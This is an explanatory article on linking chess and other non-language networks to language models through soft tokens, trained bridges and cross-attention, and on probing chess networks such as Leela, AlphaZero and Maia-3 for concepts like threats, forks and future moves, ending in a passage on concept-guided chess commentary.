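# Giving a language model the internal concepts of a chess engine or other non-language network

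## What it takes to connect a non-language network to a language model

Some neural networks are expert in a field but produce no language. Chess and Go networks, image classifiers and DNA models take in a board, a picture or a genetic sequence and output numbers such as move probabilities or category scores. Language models write fluently about the same subjects, but often with much less expertise. Since about 2021, researchers have been connecting the two kinds of network, hoping the language model can use what the other has learned.

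The source network is the network that supplies the knowledge. As it processes an input, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. Some of these track concepts, which are properties of the input that matter to the network's output, such as a piece being under threat. Most work so far uses chess, because strong chess networks are free to download and a computer can check whether a statement about a position is true.

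### How a language model takes in text

A language model works on numbers from the start. A small program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, in a table. The list's length depends on the model. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, uses 2,560 numbers per token, and the larger Qwen3-14B uses 5,120.

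After that step, the model works only with vectors. A sentence of five tokens enters Qwen3-4B as five lists of 2,560 numbers, which pass through 36 layers in sequence. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "it" can take in part of the vector for "bishop" three words earlier. A second operation then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model uses the last position's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

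The model uses its embedding table only at the input. The later layers don't check whether a vector came from the table, so a programmer can put any vector of the right length where a word's embedding would go. A vector used this way that doesn't stand for a word is called a soft token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts "hard" prompts, made of words, with "soft" prompts, made of vectors that training adjusts directly. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) points out that gradient descent, the standard training method of small repeated corrections, works on soft prompts because a vector, unlike a word, can change by any small amount.

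In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained vectors placed in front of the input to a small language model, T5-small, while keeping the model's own weights frozen (unchanged). Accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage rose from 38% to 62%. According to Patel and colleagues, replacing each trained vector with the nearest word produces gibberish and removes the gain. They suggest that this happens because word embeddings are sparse in a huge space, so the nearest word is usually far away. They add that the model received only word embeddings as input during its own training, so it may behave erratically in the gaps between them. A language model will therefore process any vector, but finding a useful one takes training.

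### What a chess network takes in and puts out

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built by volunteers. It combines a neural network with a search program that tries out continuations and uses the network to judge them. People who connect Leela to a language model are interested in the network.

Leela's network treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats 64 tokens. The input for each square holds 12 indicators, one for each of the six piece types in either colour. A square with a knight on it has a single 1 and eleven zeros, and an empty square has twelve zeros. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by the Leela team, the input also includes the same indicators for the seven preceding positions, castling and en passant rights, a count towards the fifty-move rule, and a marker for repetitions. BT4, the version described in that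 post, has 15 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers for every square, which makes 65,536 activations per position after each layer.

Two output parts, called heads, take the network's last layer as input. The policy head scores every pair of starting and destination squares, a 64-by-64 grid, with extra components for pawn promotion. The chess program then removes the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which add up to 1. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest way to combine these into one number, which is to subtract the chance of losing from the chance of winning. For example, win, draw and loss chances of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 give 0.25.

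Leela trains on games it plays against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how, for each position, the policy head learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The training uses no words such as "fork" or "threat". If the activations encode a threat, it is because this helps predict moves and results. The predictions are good. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Lichess bot that used only Leela's policy head, without search, and reached ratings above 2600.

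These are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts weak players at roughly 500 and the strongest humans at 3000, though the numbers vary between pools of players.

An engine's evaluation of a position is a number that measures how much better one side's position is, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides that an engine or model predicts. For example, in one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's knight moves to g6 (column g, row 6), a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. A threat is a move that would win material or give mate if the opponent did nothing to stop it.

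### Why the activations are useless as they stand

BT4's 1,024 numbers for a square cannot be fed directly to Qwen3-4B as a soft token, which must contain 2,560 numbers. Padding the list with zeros would fix only the length, because the 17th number in one network has no connection with the 17th number in the other.

Independently trained networks have no "common neuron-index reference frame", in the words of *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026). *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) illustrates this with two image networks trained on the same pictures. One encodes a fluffy Persian cat as a list of 512 numbers that begins 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other encodes the same cat as a list of 2,048 numbers that begins −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Both classify it correctly. The order of the numbers that results from training is arbitrary. If one shuffled all 1,024 numbers in a chess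 network's list, and shuffled the weights of the surrounding layers to match, the network would still choose exactly the same moves.

If two networks differ only in an accidental ordering of their coordinates, the difference can be undone. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on the same images of handwritten digits. The coordinates differed from run to run, but the distances between the encoded images stayed nearly the same. Maiorca uses this regularity to translate between networks, taking inputs that both have processed as fixed reference points. A chess network and a language model share fewer such points, because one was trained on piece placements and the other on text, and it is far from obvious which sentence should correspond to a given middlegame position.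 Researchers therefore usually train the layers that translate between the two networks, called the bridge, on a task.

### Four ways across

A toy example helps to compare the options. White's rook on d1 threatens Black's queen on d8, and a very small chess network represents the position with four activations: 0.5, 2, −1 and 1. Let the fourth number be 1 when the queen is under threat and 0 otherwise. (Real networks usually spread a concept over many numbers.)

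The simplest route is to write the engine's output as text and put it in the prompt. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: "Nc2: P=0.34, +0.12; e4: P=0.21, +0.08". The engine gives the knight move to c2 a probability of 0.34 and a value estimate of +0.12, and gives the pawn move to e4 slightly lower figures for both. Any language model can read this without new training. But if the list stops after two moves, it omits 45% of the probability. The text also leaves out the activations behind the figures and gives no reason for either move.

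Giving the language model the names of concepts found in the engine supplies some of the engine's reasons. A linear probe can detect these concepts. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the toy case, weights of 0, 0, 0, 1 and a threshold of 0.5 are enough. The sum is 1, which is above the threshold, so a program adds "Black's queen is under threat" to the prompt. Kim, Goh and colleagues generated chess commentary in 2025 by combining extracted concepts with a language model (described in Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). Anyone can read and check the text added to the prompt, but it covers only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand and trained a probe for.

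Soft tokens do without the words. Let the toy language model use embeddings of six numbers. A bridge from four numbers to six can be a single matrix with 24 weights:

```
     matrix            activation     soft token

[ 1   0   0   0 ]                      [  0.5 ]
[ 0   1   0   1 ]       [  0.5 ]       [  3   ]
[ 0   0   2   0 ]   x   [  2   ]   =   [ -2   ]
[ 1   0  -1   0 ]       [ -1   ]       [  1.5 ]
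[ 0   3   0   0 ]       [  1   ]       [  6   ]
[ 0   0   1   1 ]                      [  0   ]
```

Each row of the matrix produces one number of the soft token. For example, the second row adds the second and fourth activations (2 + 1 = 3). The six numbers on the right then go into the language model's input in place of a word's embedding.

The 24 weights start out random and are learned from positions with known answers, such as the engine's own best move. The language model receives the soft token followed by a question like "top move?". At first it may give the correct answer, rook takes d8, a probability of 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. The training program works backwards through the frozen language model to calculate how a small change in each of the 24 weights would affect the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers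 it. After many thousands of positions, the probability might be 0.6 and the loss 0.5. Nobody has to specify what the six numbers should be, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

Working systems differ from this mainly in size. LLAMIA, by Harini and colleagues, uses a three-layer bridge to turn 1,024 numbers from Leela into 32 soft tokens, which overwrite the embeddings of 32 placeholders in the text. The idea is older than its use in chess. The 2021 survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* describes an image encoder whose output vectors prompt a frozen language model to write a caption.

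Cross-attention adds new layers inside the language model and leaves the input text unchanged. If the model has written "White threatens the", the new layer computes a query from the vector at that point in the text, and a key and a value from the activations of each of the 64 squares. It compares the query with all the keys and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. If d8 receives a weight of 0.8, the weighted average of the values consists mostly of information about d8, and the layer adds this average to the language model's own vector. For the following word, d1 may receive most of the weight instead. In QUEEN, the system of Bhaskar and colleagues, the queries come from vectors of 2,048 numbers and the keys and values from vectors of 1,024, and learned projections convert between the two sizes. Each new layer also passes through a gate that starts at zero, so the language model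 at first behaves exactly as it did before, and the chess information comes in gradually as training opens the gate.

### Represented, carried, used

A language model connected to the chess engine Leela writes that Black's queen is in danger. Whether this sentence shows that the concept transferred from Leela to the language model depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

The source network has to represent the threat. Researchers test this by training a probe on the network's activations and checking it on positions it wasn't trained on. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it to pick a move.

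The bridge has to pass on information about the threat. In the toy matrix, only the fourth column multiplies the fourth activation, which represents the threat. If the threat is removed, the soft token's second number drops from 3 to 2 and its last from 0 to −1. If the fourth column is replaced with zeros, the soft token is the same with or without a threat, although a probe on the chess network still detects the threat perfectly. Training can cause a similar failure without anyone noticing. The loss in the example rewards naming the best move, so a bridge that passes on the move but not the reason for it would do very well. A second probe, on the bridge's output, would show that the information about the threat is missing.

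Finally, the language model has to use the vector, and it can sometimes do so without being able to describe it well. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained embeddings for new words, one at a time. The training data paired prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" with answers that had a certain trait. For one trait, heavy use of the word "like", the new embedding closed the whole gap (103%) between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples. Replacing the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it closed 32% of the gap, and using the best one-word synonym closed 5%.

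"Like" was the worst case. Over all seven traits, the embeddings closed 92% of the gap on average, the longer descriptions 83% and the best synonyms 39%. A description of a few sentences often did nearly as well as the embedding, but a single word seldom did. Some of the synonyms were odd. For an embedding that produced one-sentence answers, the model gave the synonym "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. All seven traits are features of ordinary writing, which the model already had words for. A concept from a chess network would probably be harder to name.

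A failure at any of these points leads the model to write something wrong about the threat, so the output does not show which point failed. A correct sentence does not prove that the vectors helped, because the model may have produced it from the text of the prompt or from general chess knowledge. Playing strength is also ambiguous. QUEEN plays less well than the Leela network inside it, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in language. They may be right, but a bridge that loses part of the knowledge would also lower the rating.

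## Threats, forks and future moves inside chess networks

A bridge to a language model can pass on only what the source network represents. Since about 2021, researchers have searched chess and Go networks, most often with linear probes, for the concepts that human players use and for signs that the networks compute future moves.

### How a linear probe works

Probing starts with a concept that a program can calculate for any position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. "White has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and an engine's evaluation returns a number on a scale.

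The researcher runs a large set of positions, say 100,000, through the frozen source network and saves the activations after one layer. A program calculates the concept's value for the same positions. A fitting procedure chooses the probe's weights and a constant so that the weighted sum of the activations, plus the constant, is as close as possible to the concept's value. For a yes/no concept, an extra function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. The researcher then tests the weights on positions that were not used in the fitting.

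For concepts measured on a scale, the usual score is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose three positions have threat scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the probe predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Its squared errors add up to 0.05. Guessing 0.6 every time gives 0.32, so r² is 1 − 0.05/0.32, or about 0.84. The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

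A probe with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training positions. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations after each layer, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

A probe can score well on threats even if the network has not computed them, because the board alone determines whether a threat exists and the network receives the board as input. The network's layers cannot add information about threats, only make it easier to extract. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to the raw board and to an untrained network with random weights. If the trained network's activations give clearly better predictions than both, the network has computed at least part of the concept.

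### Threats in AlphaZero

Leela is modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and both learned chess by playing against themselves. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games to probe each of AlphaZero's 20 layers at many stages of a million-step training run.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation adds up terms that programmers wrote by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety. One term, "threats", gives points for features such as undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack a more valuable piece. The version they concentrated on is a single number, White's points minus Black's. Zero can mean that neither side threatens anything or that both sides have equally serious threats, and no value shows which piece is in danger.

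They also wrote programs for 116 more specific concepts. One checks whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen. Another checks for a threat of mate, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate at once if the player to move passed.

Probes recovered many of these concepts. For Stockfish's total evaluation, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. Many concepts first became readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop.

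Stockfish's "threats" term matched AlphaZero's activations rather poorly. In the trained network, its r² rose over the first few layers and then dropped sharply. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that the match first improved and then weakened as AlphaZero got stronger during training. Probes did much better on specific threats, detecting possible queen captures and mate threats with high accuracy. For mate threats, the accuracy kept rising through the whole network.

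McGrath and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, in which case its activations could encode every individual threat and still not match Stockfish's total. The penalty on the probe's weights may also contribute. If AlphaZero marks a threatened queen by an activation at the queen's own square, a probe needs weights for all 64 squares, but the penalty pushes it to keep only those where queens are most often threatened. Under either explanation, a poor score for "threats" is weak evidence that AlphaZero doesn't represent threats. For anyone building a bridge, "the knight on e5 is under attack" is a more promising target than a total threat score.

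The rise over the early layers is gradual because each step of AlphaZero's computation mixes information only between neighbouring squares, so a bishop's attack along a whole diagonal takes several layers to work out. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts beforehand. In the first layer, they found patterns for diagonal moves that covered only short distances. In the third, one pattern corresponded to the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square.

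McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe overrated White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such a capture because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

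None of this proves that AlphaZero uses the concepts. A probe may have found something that only correlates with a concept, and it is often impossible to change one concept in a position without changing others. For example, if a queen is under attack and also shields its king, moving it to safety would put the king in check, so the new position differs in more than the threat to the queen. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but they may then produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

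### Future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues did change the activations, in a 15-layer Leela network somewhat older than BT4. They wanted to know whether the network works out future moves before it chooses the current one. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles, most of which depend on a surprising move.

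Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each puzzle with one small change to the pieces. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network's output, so that the change would mostly affect a network that detects the tactic.

They then used a method called activation patching. They ran the original puzzle through Leela, but at one layer they replaced the 768 or so numbers for a single square with those from the altered version, then let the rest of the computation run as usual. If the correct move's probability falls, the replaced numbers carried information that Leela needed.

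In the puzzle described earlier, replacing the activations for h6, the square where the two versions differ, had the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, the destination of the move Leela must choose now. The pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55.

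Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer) often copies information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The head's attention pattern contains 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. Setting the number for this pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

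A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The probe was slightly more complex than a linear one, because it multiplied the activations of two squares together.

The evidence that the network uses these representations is therefore much stronger for Leela than for AlphaZero, but it covers a narrow set of positions. Sacrifices are overrepresented. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, compared with 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The experiments also follow a single line of play, so they do not show that Leela compares several lines. One of the study's authors guesses in the forum discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* that Leela falls somewhere between simple pattern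 recognition and a general algorithm.

A future move is at least easy to put into words. "Then the rook mates on h4" takes a handful of tokens.

### Attack and defence in BT4

Probes find only the concepts that researchers thought to test. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used a training procedure to find concepts in BT4. For each part of each layer, they trained a substitute that imitates that part's output using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it stood for, and wrote a rule to check the guess. Three chess players rated how consistently the features and the network's individual neurons responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the attention parts averaged 3.73, those from the other parts averaged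 4.15, and the neurons averaged 2.05.

Some features represent threats. One marks squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one. When it is active, the rule holds 67% of the time, but it is active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. Another is for checks that an enemy rook or queen could threaten along a partly open line. Its rule holds 98% of the time when it is active, and it is active in 40% of the cases that fit. Lin and colleagues think the features miss so many cases because the network makes finer distinctions than their rules do. If so, "the queen threatens mate" covers several things that BT4 represents separately, and a bridge that uses words would need longer descriptions to distinguish them.

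One example shows how BT4 combines attack and defence. White can mate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 along the row, but a black knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture.

Lin and colleagues found a feature for squares guarded by an enemy rook. The feature was active on g7 and inactive on h7. When they copied its activation to h7, as though the rook guarded the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. They also cut the route by which three features carry information from d3 about the bishop's control of h7. This lowered the probability only to 23.4%, apparently because other features carry similar information.

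White's pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet removing the feature that represents it raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. According to Lin and colleagues, BT4 gives too much weight to defense in this position. A perfect bridge would also pass this mistake on to the language model.

They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two moves that BT4 rated highest. On average, 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Because BT4 relies on largely different features for each move, a language model given only those for the best move gets little information about why BT4 also rated the second move highly.

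### Building a fork from two threats

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. A network could represent the fork as a single pattern or as two separate attacks. In a series of forum posts beginning with *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, David Litman (2026) investigated which it does in the smallest version of Maia-3, an eight-layer network trained to imitate human players. Litman collected 500 positions in which a knight can safely attack the enemy king and queen together.

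Litman applied the network's final output step to the activations after each layer, to see what score the forking move would get if the computation ended there. In 92% of the positions, the score first passed a chosen threshold at the attention step of the sixth layer. The second-best move's score first passed it there in only 18% of positions, so this step does not simply raise the scores of good moves in general.

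In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman removed the queen from each position, moved the king out of the knight's reach, or did both.

| What the knight move attacks | Share of positions where its score passes the threshold at that step |
|---|---|
| King and queen | 92% |
| King only | 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

The scores themselves were close to additive. With invented numbers, if the check raises a move's score by 3 and the attack on the queen raises it by 2, an additive network raises the fork's score by 5. A network with a separate concept of a fork would raise it by more. Litman found that the difference between the fork's effect and the sum of the two separate effects was close to zero through most of Maia-3, with a small surplus of about 1.5 near the end. At least in its effect on the score, a fork is mostly a check plus an attack on the queen, and both are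 easy to name. A person explaining the fork would add that the opponent can answer only one of the two threats. The additive score doesn't show that step, unless the late surplus reflects it.

Tests suggest that one attention head in Maia-3's sixth layer grades knight moves in general, raising the scores of those that create real threats and lowering the scores of pointless ones. The head seemed at first to detect forks, because when it was removed, a knight fork was no longer Maia-3's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman repeated the test with pawns that fork the king and queen, and removing the head made almost no difference. A bridge based only on the knight results could have treated the head as a general fork detector and missed forks by pawns.

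All these results come from a small network set to imitate strong players. The method detects only information already in the form the output step uses, so Maia-3 could contain a separate concept of a fork in some other form.

### Words from human commentary

A program can define every concept discussed so far. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used the words of human commentators instead. They collected about 10,000 games of Go with comments by volunteer reviewers. They then trained probes on two Go networks to predict whether the comment on a position contains a given word. One network had learned from human games and the other from games against itself.

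Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing would score 0.5. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move, scored 0.69 in the network trained on human games and 0.73 in the other. "Force" scored only 0.58, perhaps because it is also an ordinary English word.

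Patterns that Tomlin and colleagues defined by rules, such as walls and ladders, were much easier to predict, with averages of 0.96 and 0.98. Much of the gap probably comes from the commentators, who often don't mention an atari because both players can see it, and who discuss captures that never happen. A probe for "atari" therefore has to predict both that the threat exists and that somebody thought it worth mentioning. A language model that comments on games also has to choose what to mention, but a board-game network has no obvious reason to represent what a reader would find interesting.

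In both networks, the rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, while the commentators' words were easiest to read in the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the words correspond to more abstract features of the game.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, their best probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

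Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorized openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these. For knight outposts, one method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They report an overall drop of 10–20%, but the drops in their detailed results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a reliance on memorized patterns.

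The Chess960 result is weak evidence of memorization in the network, because the probes were also trained only on ordinary chess. A probe can rely on features that accompany outposts in normal games but are missing in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. Training probes on Chess960 alone did not restore the accuracy, but 240 positions are very few to train on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network of the same size and found that it still produced legal moves in unfamiliar kinds of positions. This counts against pure memorization, though following the rules is much easier than judging an outpost.

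The decline in deeper layers is more serious and has at least three possible explanations. The network may replace human concepts with others that people don't have. It may use the human concepts to work out a move and then discard them. Or it may keep them in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

AlphaZero's "threats" term also faded, and McGrath and colleagues explain that the network either discards the information or changes its form. The final layers of a chess network have to produce a move, and they no longer need a fact about the centre once the network has used it. Lin and colleagues' findings on BT4 fit this explanation. In the deeper layers, the influential features gather on the starting and destination squares of the chosen move, which are the two squares the policy head needs.

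Some human concepts persist into the late layers. In AlphaZero, mate threats became easier to detect all the way through the network. In BT4, a feature in the fourteenth of 15 layers marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give check. It is active in 75% of the cases that fit this description, and 65% of its activations fit it. Both concepts bear directly on the next move, while control of the centre matters over many moves. A network that narrows a position down to one move would plausibly keep information about immediate threats longest.

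A more flexible probe could in principle show whether information is lost or only changes form. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small neural network that took in the activations of the whole position. It scored only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, well below the simpler methods, so its failure in the deep layers is weak evidence either way. They also did not compare their main results with a raw-board or untrained-network baseline, so the high scores in early layers may partly reflect how easily a probe can recognize these concepts from the placement of the pieces.

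Such comparisons do exist for pins, which are pieces that cannot move without exposing their king. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), a linear probe on the same 270-million-parameter network detected pins much better than probes on the raw board or an untrained network. Changing the activations along the direction the probe found altered the network's evaluations, but rarely the move it recommended. A nearly unrelated direction, for any king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect.

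On balance, the evidence suggests that the network is more likely to change the format of human concepts, or to use them and then drop them, than to switch entirely to alien ones. Networks may well have some concepts that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes teaching a few of these to grandmasters. But a probe for a human concept cannot find them, and its failure is not evidence that they exist.

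All three explanations raise the same problem for a bridge. Some of the reasons for the engine's best move may be readable only in earlier layers, so a language model connected only to the last layer, where the move itself is easiest to extract, could miss them. Harini and colleagues ran their own layer-by-layer probes for LLAMIA, and QUEEN connects its language model to the chess network at every layer.

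## Naming an engine's concepts in a prompt: concept-guided commentary

Once a probe has found a concept in a chess network, a program can write the concept's name into a language model's prompt. Researchers have mostly tried this on chess commentary, where the task is to explain a move already played.

### What earlier commentary systems passed across

Commentary generators used engine output well before today's large language models. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected more than 298,000 move-comment pairs from about 11,000 annotated games. Their text generator received scores from an external engine and features defined by programmers, such as which pieces attack which.

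Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, argued that continuous vectors suit a text generator better than separate features of this kind. They built a neural chess engine into the generator. The engine learned from 36 million moves by players rated 2000 or higher and from games against itself. It turns the board into vectors, and the generator uses attention to draw on them as it writes each word. For a comment on a player's plans, the engine first plays several moves against itself and also passes on vectors for the resulting boards. For a comment on a move's quality, it passes on the change in winning chances.

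Harini and colleagues list this system among those that give a language model text descriptions of engine output, but its generator received vectors. Unlike in LLAMIA and QUEEN, the engine wasn't frozen. It was trained together with the generator, so the engine's vectors could shift towards whatever helped the writing.

Ten workers who were good at chess rated comments on 150 moves from 1 to 5, with two workers for each move.

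| Source of the comments | Accuracy | Insight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the forum | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Fixed templates | 4.03 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| Zang and colleagues, weaker engine | 3.62 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| Zang and colleagues, stronger engine | 3.74 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Zang and colleagues, stronger engine, one model for all comment types | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

The templates were the most accurate, ahead of the human commentators, but scored lowest for insight. Zang and colleagues also take the ratings as a sign that better play leads to better comments. The stronger engine won 44 of 100 games against the weaker one, drew 55 and lost one. Its comments scored 0.19 points higher overall, a small difference for a sample of this size.

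In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a chess engine's judgments to a language model as text tags. They first trained the model, BART, on human comments paired with tags that a program had extracted from them. One tag gave the quality of the move, from "excellent" to "blunder", and another gave any better move that the commentator suggested. BART learned to write comments that fit the tags. For a new position, a program produced the tags from the engine Leela's analysis instead. It compared the winning chances after the move with those after Leela's preferred move, chose a quality tag based on the difference, and added the preferred move as the suggestion.

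Judges preferred these comments to those of the 2018 system in 72% to 75% of cases, depending on the type of comment. But the 2018 system also used an older kind of language model. Lee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with a version of BART that received the same lists of pieces and attacks but no tags. The judges preferred the tagged version in 54% to 59% of cases. Each figure is based on 100 comparisons, so the lower ones are hard to distinguish from an even split.

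Their error analysis is more informative. In one example, the model correctly called a move good but gave a false reason. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning errors often concern information missing from the input. Leela's quality tag contains a verdict without reasons, so the language model had to invent them.

### From activations to names

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025) present a system called Concept-guided Chess Commentary in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*. It looks for concepts in the activations of a Leela network called T78 and passes the names of the most relevant ones to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

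The concepts come from Stockfish 8, whose handwritten evaluation includes the "threats" term discussed earlier. For each concept, Stockfish's scores separate positions where the concept is strongly present from positions where it is not. Kim and colleagues run the positions through T78 and save the activations after layer 40. They then fit a support vector machine, a kind of linear probe that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. The concept's direction is at right angles to this boundary. The further a position's activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

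To rank the concepts for a move, the system scores the position on each concept before and after the move and looks for the largest changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network had only two activations, with (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for threats and (0.8, −0.6) as the direction for mobility. A move changes the activations from (1, 0.5) to (2, 2).

```
              before the move               after the move              change

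threats    0.6 x 1 + 0.8 x 0.5 = 1.0     0.6 x 2 + 0.8 x 2 = 2.8       +1.8
mobility   0.8 x 1 - 0.6 x 0.5 = 0.5     0.8 x 2 - 0.6 x 2 = 0.4       -0.1
```

"Threats" comes first, so its name goes into the prompt. In the example that Kim and colleagues illustrate, GPT-4o receives three names.

This ranking favours concepts whose scores the move has changed. If Black is already threatening something and White makes an irrelevant pawn move, the score for threats will hardly change. The prompt may then leave out "threats", although the most important thing to say about White's move is that it ignores the threat.

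The probe for threats was 93% accurate. McGrath and colleagues had much less success probing AlphaZero for the same Stockfish term, but they tried to predict its exact value, which is harder than telling high values from low ones. The two studies also used different networks.

High accuracy makes it unclear how much Leela adds to the prompt. Stockfish 8 can calculate a threat score for any position without a neural network, and a probe that matches Stockfish 93% of the time mostly reproduces that score. The remaining 7% could be positions that Leela evaluates better than Stockfish's formula does, or they could be errors by the probe.

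Bhaskar and colleagues wrote a program to generate an alternative set of training explanations for QUEEN. The program calculates how each move changes a list of handcrafted features, including threats, mobility and king safety. It ranks the changes by size and uses templates to describe up to three of them. For a black knight move to f6, the program generated sentences saying that the move centralizes the knight, leaves White's pawn on e4 undefended and gives the knight more scope. The program uses the same ranking idea as Kim and colleagues' system, but it doesn't use activations, and its sentences include squares.

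### How well the comments turned out

Kim and colleagues took their test moves from the 2018 forum data. They compared GPT-4o on its own, GPT-4o with an engine's assessment of the move, and GPT-4o with both the assessment and the concept names. This design separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of information about the move's quality, which Lee and colleagues had already tried to supply.

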